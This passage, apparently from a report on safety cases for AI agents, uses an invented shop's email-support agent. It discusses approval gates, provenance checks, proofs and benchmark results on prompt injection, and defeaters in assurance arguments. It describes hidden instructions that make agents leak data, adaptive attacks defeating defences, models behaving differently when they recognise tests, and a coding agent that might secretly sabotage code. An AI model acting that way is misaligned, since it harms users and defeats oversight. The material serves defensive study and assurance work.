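- An exact conclusion covers every possible run, as long as the stated assumptions hold.
- A suite conclusion covers a named set of recorded runs and nothing else.
- A risk bound puts a ceiling on the probability of a violation, with a stated confidence, for runs drawn from a specified distribution.
- A descriptive result reports a measurement, such as how many failures a monitor caught, without meeting any of these standards.

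Whoever writes the safety case decides in advance which kind of conclusion would be enough for each requirement. Huang calls this the acceptance contract. An assurance ledger gives every requirement a status. A requirement is established if the evidence meets the contract. It is addressed but not established if some method could check it but the evidence is missing, too weak or includes a violation. It is unaddressed if no method in use could check it. The ledger therefore lists requirements that nobody tested, which a folder of passed tests would leave out.

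The shop's contracts might look like this:

| Claim | Contract | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1, unapproved sends | Risk bound of 1 in 100,000 actions, with 95% confidence | The model's behaviour varies, and no gate checks outgoing mail |
| C2, refunds above the limit | Exact | A fixed rule can refuse every forbidden call |
| C3, redirection by incoming mail | Exact, as the shop has worded it | The claim allows no exceptions |
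| C4, detection and reversal within an hour | Risk bound on late responses | People and alerts vary in speed |

### What a gate makes exact

Suppose a customer writes that a £140 coffee machine arrived broken, and the model writes a refund call. The gate handles it in five steps:

1. It receives the tool's name, the order number and the amount. It does not receive the customer's email or the model's reasons, so wording that persuades the model has no effect on it.
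2. It compares the amount with the £100 limit and passes any call at or below the limit to the payment service.
3. For a larger amount, it searches for an unused approval of that order and that amount.
4. If it finds none, it refuses the call and returns the refusal to the model.
5. If it finds one, it marks the approval as used and orders the payment in a single operation, so that a second call arriving at the same moment cannot use the same approval.

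Let *g*(*s*, *a*) equal 1 if the rule forbids call *a* in recorded state *s*, and 0 otherwise. Huang's guarantee for the deployment with the gate is that, at every step of every run, a call *a* executes only if *g*(*s*, *a*) = 0. The guarantee holds only if every refund call passes through the gate, the records the gate checks are still in force when the payment goes out, and the gate's code implements the rule correctly. The shop can test the code thoroughly because the rule is so short.

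The gate's guarantee covers only what is recorded. It can confirm that an approval exists for the coffee machine, but not that the machine is broken. Huang makes the same distinction for a phone company's agent. A gate can enforce the rule "never restore a line after reading that its contract has ended", but it can't ensure that the agent never restores a line whose contract has in fact ended, because the record may be wrong.

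The protection from step 3 also depends on how specifically the approval is worded. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an assistant whose user approves each reply before it is sent. If an approval covers the next use of the email tool with any content, a hidden instruction can make the assistant use that approval to send a message full of private data, and the software then blocks the reply the user wanted to send. Approving the exact message prevents this. At the shop, an approval for "a refund" would let an attacker substitute their own order for the customer's.

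Some gates use a classifier instead of fixed rules. In Auto Mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passes each tool call through a classifier that is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A classifier can catch dangerous actions that no rule covers, but it can also misclassify a call. The evidence that it works therefore has to come from samples, and cannot support an exact conclusion about which actions the agent takes.

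A gate cannot enforce a duty to act, because it can only refuse calls, not make them. Huang's example of such a duty is "perform a diagnostic after every repair". A gate that refused every refund would satisfy C2, but customers with broken kettles would get no money. This is loss L3, which the shop left out of its safety case.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Every model's most common fault was leaving out a required tool call, which accounted for 35% to 57% of its failures. Naik and colleagues then added checks before each call, including one that looks for skipped steps and sends the agent back to revise its plan. With Claude Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and caused 2 of the 429 previously successful scenarios to fail. Such a check can remind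 the agent of a step but cannot carry it out, so the shop would need a separate program that lists every refund request left unanswered after, say, two days and passes it to a member of staff.

### Tracking where data came from

Comparing numbers is not enough to establish C1, because under the shop's policy the permitted recipient depends on whose data a message contains. A gate that reads only the recipient's address cannot determine whose data it contains. A provenance check records where each value in a call came from.

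*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places such a check at the last point before a call takes effect. The software freezes the call's values and traces each one to its origin, such as the user's request, a web page or a stored record. If it finds a path from an untrusted or protected source to an unsafe effect, it cuts the path, usually by blocking the call. It also lists the call's effects and compares them with what the user's own request authorizes, and text from the model cannot widen that authority.

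Li and colleagues explain why a company often cannot settle the matter when it installs a tool. They describe a mail add-on that sends whatever message body the model supplies, with instructions that tell the model how to write it. One version's instructions call for a fixed template, and another's tell the model to copy in a password. The code is identical, so a reviewer who relies on it has to treat both versions alike, and the difference appears only after the model has filled in the message.

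The proofs in *PACE* cover only the paths that its records represent. The software recognises a protected value after certain standard re-encodings, but it can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a value split into pieces. This is a serious gap for the shop because a support agent routinely paraphrases.

The proofs and the test scores also apply to different versions. The certified version keeps every cut and rechecks the final call. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the software can restore a call that the path check would have blocked, or repair a call without certifying it again. On eight benchmarks, the tested version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14, with a loss of at most three percentage points in task success. Under Huang's ledger, these are two deployments. The proof can apply to the tested version only if its final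 action keeps the cut, and the scores are little evidence of how useful the certified version would be.

The shop would also have difficulty applying Li and colleagues' approach, which derives authority from an authenticated user's request, because the shop's agent takes requests from strangers. The agent's authority would have to come from the shop's written policy, and the sender's address would be the only clue to who sent a request.

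### Proofs about injection

A proof can cover every wording an attacker might choose, provided that someone first defines what counts as secure. Under one strict definition, nothing the attacker receives may depend on private data. Dongol points out that this would rule out a calendar assistant whose purpose is to tell people when its user is free.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan, under the same monitor, but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent also has every leak that the agent has. If a hidden instruction makes the agent reveal the user's free hours, this doesn't count as an additional leak, because an ordinary meeting request would make the reference agent reveal them too. If the instruction also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent is not relatively secure, because no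 email could make the reference agent send the code.

A fence is a rule that withdraws tools from the agent partway through a task. The main result is that every plan is relatively secure if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. If the monitor withdraws them later, an injected call can get through first. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the time at which the model obeys is fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Dongol checked the theory with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and used it to prove or refute security for 25 small example agents.

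The shop's agent falls outside this theory. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan from which to define a reference. He also excludes attacks that make an agent do something harmful without leaking data, such as paying a fraudster £90. A fence that blocks email after the first read would also stop the agent from answering anybody. The definition would not capture that loss, because the reference agent would not answer either, so Dongol advises checking separately that the agent still completes its tasks.

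The shop could rebuild its agent around a plan in which ordinary code looks up the record matching the sender's address, gives the model only that record, and sets the reply's recipient, while the model writes the text. A hidden instruction could then spoil the wording but could not fetch another customer's history. According to a 2026 SC Media article by a writer from the security company Sophos, no mainstream agent software had yet adopted the best-known designs of this kind.

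A verdict of relative security can be weaker than it sounds, even within its scope. Suppose a plan tells strangers whether a postcode they guess is correct, and an injection makes the agent reveal the postcode outright. The agent is still secure under the basic definition, because for any two postcodes, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol gives a similar example and defines a stricter version of the property. A reader of the safety case should check which version a proof uses before relying on it.

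### What 456 recorded runs established

When no gate or proof can settle a claim, the next best evidence is a set of runs that somebody can examine. Huang used 456 published runs, four attempts at each of 114 tasks, from a benchmark in which an agent handles support for a phone company. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date, but the study mainly compares methods of checking.

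The benchmark's own outcome-based scoring failed 231 runs. It passed a run in which the agent read that a line's contract had ended, restored the line anyway and then handed the customer to a human, because the scoring required only the handover.

Huang next checked the runs against twenty rules taken from the company's policy. He set aside a formatting rule that the agent broke in 452 runs. The other nineteen flagged 338 runs, which brought the total flagged by either method to 391. The 391 runs included 30 in which the agent restored a line after reading that its contract had ended. The benchmark had scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

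An agent can follow every rule and still take an action that makes no sense given what it has read. In one run, the agent checked a customer's data usage before selling a top-up, as the rule required. It read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer that plenty was left, but then sold the top-up for two dollars anyway. To catch such cases, Huang tested whether certain actions and statements were supported by what the agent had read. This check flagged 117 runs, including 71 that the benchmark had passed, and raised the total to 401.

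The last method was a monitor that learns to predict failure from the early steps of a run. Huang trained it on the benchmark's verdicts and set it to raise false alarms on up to 10% of successful runs. It flagged six runs that the other methods had not, bringing the total to 407. These six are weak evidence of failure because the benchmark had passed them all and they could be false alarms. The monitor and the benchmark agreed on 161 failures, compared with about 93 expected from independent methods with the same flag rates. This agreement confirms little because the monitor learned from the benchmark. The monitor caught none of the 30 contract violations.

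No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang does not count them as compliant, because each method can find only the failures it checks for. Seven of the twenty rules met their suite contract, meaning they applied at least once and the agent never broke them. One of the seven is the rule about checking usage, which the agent obeyed before selling the pointless top-up.

Huang also replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a gate, which refused all of them. His ledger therefore lists the rule against restoring such lines twice, as violated in the original deployment and as exact, under the usual assumptions, in the deployment with the gate. The replay does not show what the agent would do after a refusal, such as apologise to the customer or look for another route. Finding that out would require new runs with the gate in place.

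### From no failures to a bound on risk

Suppose an agent gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

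Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. A hundred clean trials give a bound of about 3%. The confidence level means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

For C1, the shop would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials. The shop could simulate that many conversations, but the bound would then hold only for simulated customers. Trials with real customers could come only from live operation.

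The formula's result also depends on what counts as a trial. One of the phone company's rules allows the agent at most one tool call per message, and the agent never broke it in 456 runs. Treating all the runs as independent gives a bound of about 0.7%. Huang considers this optimistic because the four attempts at each task tend to have similar outcomes. He counts each of the 114 tasks as one trial, which gives a bound of 2.6%.

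The same choice matters greatly for a well-known test of Auto Mode. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack agents with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Each scenario was run ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode, for a reported success rate of 0.00%.

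If all 720 attempts are independent, the bound is about 0.42%. If the ten runs of each scenario always end the same way, there are only 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4.1% (4.2% by the 3/*n* shortcut). The appropriate figure probably lies in between. Neither figure covers attacks unlike those in the set, so the result is compatible with a later one that Crosley describes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, where an outside tester reported a high success rate on a small sample.

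A tenfold difference in the bound can decide whether a claim holds. Suppose, for illustration, that the shop obtained an equally clean result for its own agent and that one incoming email in 1,000 was an attack. With one incoming email for each reply, the shop would receive about 333 attacks in 90 days. At a success rate of 0.42%, between one and two would succeed on average, within the three unapproved sends that C1 allows, but at 4.1% almost 14 would succeed.

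Even a small bound on wrong outcomes does not limit how often the agent breaks policy while reaching a correct outcome. Huang proves that the shop would need a second bound on these violations, which it could add to the first.

### Attackers who look for the exception

The zero-failure bound assumes that future trials come from the same distribution as past ones. That is plausible for customers emailing about broken kettles, who aren't trying to defeat the agent. But an attacker can observe what fails and try something else, so the success rate of the best attack someone can find matters more than the average over a list of attacks.

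Suppose one attack wording in 240 works, which is about the rate the optimistic bound for Auto Mode allows. An attacker who tries wordings at random needs about 240 emails to find one that works. The shop receives thousands of emails a day, so 240 odd ones spread over a week might go unnoticed.

A published success rate means little without the attack budget, which is the number and kind of attempts the attacker could make. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode on. This gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate if each scenario counts as one trial. Without the added protection, the success rate was 3.7%, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The card also includes a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers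 succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8.

The Gray Swan result depends on the number of attempts. The 2.0% rate after 15 attempts would rise to about 18% after 150 if every case were equally hard and every attempt independent. The real figure could be lower, because some cases may resist any number of attempts, or higher, because an attacker learns from failures.

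*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports 288 sessions in which Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, met planted attacks and never proposed an unauthorised action. The sessions were meant to measure how well a protective layer works, but they gave no information about that because the model proposed nothing harmful even without the layer. The shop should therefore test its own gate by sending it forbidden refund calls directly, instead of waiting for the model to make one.

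Research on defences gives little reason to expect that a good score against fixed attacks will last. Dongol reports that in 2025 Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, could bypass twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The article in SC Media adds that human attackers defeated all twelve. Li and colleagues let an attacker adapt to their provenance check, and it reached none of 30 forbidden targets. However, they describe the search as reduced in scale, and even if the 30 attempts had been random trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attacker's success rate would be 9.5%.

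### Whether agents will always be open to injection

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that prompt injection has no complete solution. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and what authorizes the transfer. They apply the same questions to an agent's actions.

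An attacker can give a false answer to any of these questions that would justify the action if it were true. For example, an email requesting a travel refund might say that the head of department has approved it. An agent with no independent way to check cannot tell whether this is true. It will refuse some legitimate refunds if it rejects all such claims, and pay some fraudsters if it accepts them. Even when the agent has the facts right, an attacker can invent a reason to act, such as an important client who will leave unless somebody confirms a meeting today. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

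The experiments suggest that this danger arises in practice. Under 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against an email assistant, but 96.7% succeeded once an automated attacker could adjust the context. In another test, the user asked only for a summary of emails, which claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. A standard model wrongly replied to 54.0% of them, and a version trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88.2%. The training may have taught the model to resist suspicious phrasing without teaching it whose permission counts.

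The argument is sound for an agent that must decide from the text it is given. It is weaker where a check can use evidence that the attacker cannot write. The shop's gate ignores emails that claim approval and looks in the approval records instead. This has the drawback that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict, since a manager's genuine approval by email does not count until the manager enters it in the system. At 30 refunds a day, the shop can accept that drawback.

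Replies to customers are harder because any rule the shop chooses will either turn away some honest customers or answer some impostors. For example, sending order details only to the address on record protects customers from impostors but shuts out an honest customer who has lost access to that address.

The existence of a successful attack also does not establish how often attacks succeed. An agent can be vulnerable to injection and still stay within C1's limit if attacks are rare and most of them fail. But C3 states that text in incoming mail never redirects the agent, and neither tests nor any known training method can establish that. The shop's ledger therefore lists C3 as addressed but not established. The shop can replace C3 with a claim about a named set of attacks and a stated budget, and rely on limits outside the model to contain the attacks that get through. It must record the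 remaining doubt in the safety case as a defeater and weigh it.

### How far results depend on the software around the model

Developers usually publish scores for a model, but the shop's claims are about a whole deployment. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) studied the difference by combining five models with four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that manages its instructions, tools and permissions. They ran each of the 20 combinations once on each of 328 cases, or 6,560 runs in total. Each case adds one attack to an ordinary office task, through a user's message, a file, a web page, an add-on skill, stored memory or an MCP service.

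In 4,461 runs (68.0%), the agent did something that Zhou and colleagues had defined in advance as unsafe, including prohibited attempts that had no effect. The agent also completed its task in 97% of these unsafe runs, so a company that checked only whether tasks were completed would have missed nearly all of them. Huang describes this gap between outcomes and violations.

The 68.0% is a descriptive result from attacks that Zhou and colleagues wrote themselves and fixed in advance, with no defences beyond those built into each harness. It does not estimate the failure rate of any company's agent or contradict the clean result for Auto Mode, which came from other models with more protection. The comparisons between combinations are more informative because every combination faced the same cases.

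Zhou and colleagues compare combinations of model and harness on a rate that excludes safe runs in which the agent may never have met the attack. This rate ranged from 58.0% to 93.7%. Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest rate of the five models in every harness, ranging from 58.0% to 63.9%. OpenClaw had the lowest rate with three models and Hermes with the other two, so no harness was best for every model. Each combination ran each case only once, so small differences may be due to chance, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a harness caused any of them.

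The route of the attack seemed to matter more. Covertly embedded instructions succeeded in 98.7% of cases through add-on skills and 46.5% through MCP services. These figures compare different tasks, so Zhou and colleagues also grouped cases that shared a task, a method of attack and an intended harm. Within these groups, the average difference between routes was 40.6 percentage points. That figure is hard to interpret because nearly every group has only two cases with one run each, which makes the difference in those groups either 0 or 100 points. If every run had a 68% chance of being unsafe, whatever the route, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 44 points.

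Naik and colleagues found that the surrounding software had a much smaller effect. They ran their six models in three agent frameworks, and each model's average score varied by less than four points across them. Most of their scenarios contained no attack, and they gave every framework the same instructions and tools, which removed much of the difference between frameworks. Seven of the eight researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the frameworks.

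The differences are larger in some areas than in the averages. On customer service, the area closest to the shop's, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 61.4 and 75.2 depending on the framework. With 118 scenarios, part of that spread may be chance, but a shop that chose the model on its average score could badly misjudge how well it would work there. It is safer to test with the same software, version and permissions as the live agent.

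## Finding, answering and weighing defeaters

The shop cannot establish C3, its claim that text in incoming mail does not redirect the agent, because an attacker may always find wording that works. The shop has to record that doubt in its safety case and explain how it will respond. Safety engineers use "defeater" to mean any reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

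### Three kinds of defeater

The idea of a defeater owes much to the philosopher John Pollock, who studied how new information can undermine a person's grounds for a belief. He distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the belief is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence does not support the belief. For example, a person may believe a wall is red because it looks red. If the painter says she used white paint, her statement is a rebutting defeater. If a red lamp is shining on the wall, the lamp is an undercutting defeater, because the wall may still be red but its appearance is no longer evidence of that.

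Safety engineers add a third kind, the undermining defeater, which is a doubt about the quality of the evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe all three kinds in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, where they try to measure confidence in an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The shop could encounter each kind of defeater in its case for C1, which allows one unapproved external send per 100,000 outward actions. Suppose it has run a large test with simulated customers, and the program checking the agent's replies counted no unapproved sends.

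| Kind | Example against C1 (invented) | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The live mail log for the last 90 days shows 12 replies to the wrong people | C1 is false, so the shop must change the agent or weaken the claim |
| Undermining | The checking program ignored people copied into a reply | The count is unreliable, so the shop must correct the program and check the replies again |
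| Undercutting | The simulated customers never forwarded other people's mail | The count is correct but shows little about real customers, so the shop needs different tests |

Each kind of defeater needs a different answer. Running the simulated test ten more times would not answer the undercutting defeater, because every run would use the same unrealistic mail.

### Settling a defeater

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein built a method, eliminative argumentation, around defeaters. The safety case's author lists the reasons why a claim might be false and gains confidence in it by ruling them out. For C2, the claim that no refund above the limit goes out without approval, the list might include a call that bypasses the gate, an expired approval that the gate accepts, and a single approval that is used for two refunds. Evidence is useful only if it helps to rule out one of these reasons. A thousand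 more ordinary refunds would rule out none of them, but trying to reach the payment service without going through the gate would test for a bypass. The method's weakness is that the list may be incomplete.

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, uses the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation and has three stages, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe it. The safety case's author first builds a positive case in which each conclusion follows from the items below it. Evidence rarely guarantees a conclusion by itself, so the author adds a side-claim stating the assumption behind that step. In one example, a company has successfully tested its procedure for taking a dangerous AI system offline, and the side-claim is that the test represents real conditions.

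The second stage is a negative case, in which people look for defeaters and try to settle them. In the same illustration, one defeater is evidence that managers do not follow the procedure when under pressure to keep the system running. Without the side-claim, a reader could easily accept the test and overlook this problem.

A useful record of a defeater gives the doubt in one sentence, the part of the case it attacks, its status, and the arguments and evidence for and against it. There are four possible outcomes:

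- If the evidence refutes the defeater, the claim regains its support.
- If the evidence sustains the defeater, the developer has to change the system or the argument.
- If only a minor doubt remains, the developer can assess the risk and knowingly accept it as a residual doubt.
- If nobody can settle the defeater, the claim stays unsupported, and so does every claim above it.

The third stage checks whether the residual doubts are acceptable. The whole process aims for an "indefeasible" justification, by which Bloomfield and Rushby mean that the search for doubts has been so thorough that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". This standard permits small doubts and does not guarantee that the decision will turn out to be right. Reviewers must judge which doubts are credible, so two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a case meets the standard.

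Accepting a residual doubt means estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found this difficult for new kinds of cyberattack, because nobody can estimate the risk from an attack that nobody has imagined. They suggest emphasizing a system's ability to withstand and recover from harm more. For C3, the shop likewise cannot say how likely a successful new attack is, but it can limit the damage. A redirected agent could currently send thousands of customer records to a stranger, so the shop should not accept the doubt until it has restricted which records the agent can read and where it can send them.

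### Looking for defeaters

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which affects what they notice. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend dividing the work as in a courtroom. The case's writers argue for safety as strongly as they can, and challengers from the team, the wider organisation and outside it try to defeat the argument. In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that the case has failed and asks why it most likely failed. Outside reviewers of a missile defence system, for example, found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved credited this partly to the reviewers' mindset, because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

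Challengers can also work through a list of common faults, such as a word that changes meaning between a claim and its evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also ask whether a case holds together only because its authors drew the system's boundary too narrowly. The shop should ask this because its case leaves out L3, the customer who never gets a refund or an answer.

Guidance from another field can reveal further gaps. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues compared their trial case with British guidance on employees who harm their own organisation, and found that they had not considered whether an AI agent might influence employees or help an outsider gain access.

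### Three defeaters against C1 and C3

An obvious doubt about C1 is that the test mail may not resemble real mail. In an invented example, an agent misdirects one in 500,000 replies to simple emails, but one in 20,000 replies to emails that contain a forwarded message. If 2% of the test emails contain a forwarded message, the agent makes about 0.27 unapproved sends per 100,000 outward actions, well within C1's limit. If the real share is 20%, the same agent's rate is about 1.07 and C1 is false.

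The shop can answer this defeater by replaying its real mail to the agent, with a recorder in place of the sending connector, and counting the replies that would have broken the policy. Ninety days of mail is about 333,000 messages, slightly more than the 300,000 clean trials that C1's risk bound needs. Long exchanges still need simulation, because a recorded customer cannot answer the agent's questions. A good result would answer most of the doubt about honest customers, but replay cannot settle the doubt about attackers, which remains under C3.

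Another defeater is that a connector's tool description has changed since the tests. Suppose the database provider rewrites "look up a customer's record" as "look up a customer's record and those of others at the same address". The agent may now read a neighbour's data and include it in a reply. The change makes one of the shop's assumptions false and undercuts every earlier test of C1 and C3, because those tests used a different deployment.

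This defeater is easy to answer. At the start of each session, a program compares the tool descriptions with the saved copies and stops the agent if any text differs. If everything matches, the defeater is refuted for that session. Otherwise it stands until the shop has reviewed the change and repeated the affected tests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues use a similar rule in their case for a coding agent. After an update, the agent may only propose changes until it passes its checks again. The comparison cannot detect when the provider changes what a tool does but not its description, so the shop also needs test calls with known answers.

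The hardest of the three defeaters is that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Test emails often have obvious signs, such as invented names or the same phrasing in every attack. If the model is more careful when it detects these signs, its test scores will make it look safer with real mail than it is. The defeater applies even if the shop doesn't know why the model does this.

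The shop can test for the effect by placing the same hidden instruction in an obviously artificial email and in a copy of a real one. If the agent follows the instruction more often in the realistic email, that supports the defeater, and the shop can no longer rely on scores from the artificial mail. If the results match, the doubt shrinks but remains, because the model may have detected something that both versions share.

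Changing the design may help more than running another test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone cannot justify confidence beyond everyday risks, and that nobody yet understands the inner workings of AI models well enough to supply the missing confidence. They recommend surrounding the model with simpler safeguards that engineers can verify. In the purest form of this approach, the safety argument does not rely on the model behaving well.

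The redesign in which ordinary code chooses the customer record and the recipient would follow this advice. C1 would then depend much less on whether the model recognises tests. The redesign does not establish C3, because C3 is about the model's own behaviour. The shop therefore adopts the narrower C3, limited to a named set of attacks and a stated number of attempts, and records as a residual doubt that the model may recognise tests.

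### Seventeen open defeaters in one case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published a longer list of defeaters in August 2026. Their trial involves a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people. Its managers want a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

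The part of the case about scheming has three supporting arguments: the model lacks the ability to sabotage the code secretly, reviews and automated checks catch harmful code, and physical limits on the robots prevent injury if bad code gets through. The team listed 18 defeaters, 11 of them in the category of inability, four about controls and three about the structure of the case. Only one is closed. Half of the list appears here:

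| Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown that human oversight works as well on AI as on people | Superseded by a new claim | Low |
| The AI may act faster than oversight can respond | Unresolved | High |
| Properties that the code checks rely on may share a weakness | Open | High |
| One check, which looks for harm spread over several code changes, has no precedent | Unresolved | Moderate |
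| The model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour | Open | High for the inability argument; does not apply to controls |
| Tools and memory may give the model abilities that it lacked in tests | Open | High |
| Nobody has derived the target of 1 in 10,000 | Open | Moderate |
| Long use of the agent may change how employees behave | Open | High; more evidence cannot settle it |
| Teams forbidden to use the agent may use it undetected | Open | Moderate; monitoring might help |

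The closed defeater shows how changing the argument can settle a doubt. RobotCorp had assumed, following Google DeepMind's safety case, that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI system. The team could not find a measurement that would confirm or refute this, so it replaced the assumption with a claim that a test could prove false. The new claim is that RobotCorp's checks detect at least a set share of harmful changes planted by an attacker who writes code as well as the company's best reviewer.

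Dropping the old assumption also removed four other doubts, because all of them challenged the idea that a human reviewer can outperform the agent. Other doubts needed new controls. For example, harm might occur between detecting bad code and shutting down the agent, so the design keeps code out of the product until it has passed every check. If a problem emerges later, the company removes all of the agent's work since the last verified version. Code already in robots sold to customers remains a problem, which the team recorded as a remaining risk.

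Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons why the case can hold despite so many open defeaters. First, an open defeater points to missing evidence or argument, which does not by itself mean that the case will fail. Second, many of the defeaters would be fatal to a case based on inability alone, but this case relies mainly on its controls. They plan to delete the inability argument because they expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models. They cite OpenAI's agents, which showed stealth and situational awareness in their attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

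These reasons support further work on the case, but not using the agent. Deleting the inability argument would remove most of the list but make the case rely more on the controls, and RobotCorp has yet to gather the evidence for its code checks. The doubt about a shared weakness is also serious, because one weakness could defeat several checks. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the top claim is still unsupported. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and changed the decision to match, so RobotCorp's managers are now deciding only whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

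### Adding up the doubts

Some developers want to reduce a list of doubts to one number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's doubt is 5% about claim C1, 2% about C2, 5% about the narrower C3 and 3% about C4. Each percentage is the shop's estimate of the chance that a claim is false, rather than a failure rate. For C1, it is the chance that the true rate of unapproved sends is above the limit.

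The overall case requires all four claims to be true. The probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts:

5% + 2% + 5% + 3% = 15%

As with the care-home robot's three guarantees, this limit holds however the claims depend on each other. If they are independent, the total is slightly lower:

1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 14.2%

The total reaches 15% only if no two claims can be false together. If a single cause tends to make several claims false at once, as a successful attack through the mailbox might, the total could be as low as 5%, the largest doubt about any one claim. The shop must also add any doubt about whether C1 to C4 are enough. A 5% chance that the hazard analysis missed something important would raise the maximum total to 20%.

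The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are hard to justify. A risk bound with 95% confidence accounts only for sampling error. If the shop supports C1 with such a bound, it has roughly used up the 5% before it considers whether the test mail was realistic.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried both calculations on a small part of a cyber risk case. The claim was that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. It depended on seven items, which they gave illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave less than 20% confidence in the claim, and adding up the doubts left zero confidence. To reach 95% overall, each item would need a probability of about 99.3%. One item was a forecast that executives would shut down a profitable system within a day, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of that.

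The calculation can also penalise careful work, because an author who splits a vague claim into ten precise ones, each with a small doubt, may get a lower score than one who left the claim vague. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute values mean little and recommend using them for comparisons, such as finding where more work would raise confidence most. In an interview study that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

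Barrett, Fox and colleagues also asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 different kinds of expert, to estimate how likely eight published defeaters were to be true. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points, but copies of one model may share the same mistakes. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, a range too narrow to help much in deciding which of those seven defeaters matters most.

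### Which defeater to tackle first

Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose an order of work that depends less on exact figures. A team starts with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case. It ranks the rest with a score:

score = (probability that the defeater is true + gain in confidence from refuting it) ÷ effort

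The team estimates each value between 0 and 1 and can give them different weights. With equal weights and invented estimates, the shop's three defeaters would score as follows:

| Defeater | Probability | Gain | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool description has changed | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.40 |
| Test mail does not resemble real mail | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| The model recognises tests | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

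The changed description ranks first, although it is the least likely to be true, because checking it takes so little effort. That ranking is sensible, but the formula adds probability to gain, and gains are usually much smaller numbers. A likely defeater that hardly matters can therefore outrank an unlikely one that matters a lot. Barrett, Fox and colleagues noticed this difference in size in their own example and advise teams to test how much the weights affect the order.

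The formula also assumes that refuting a defeater increases confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open whether it does or only restores the confidence people had before somebody raised the doubt.

### Defeaters written by language models

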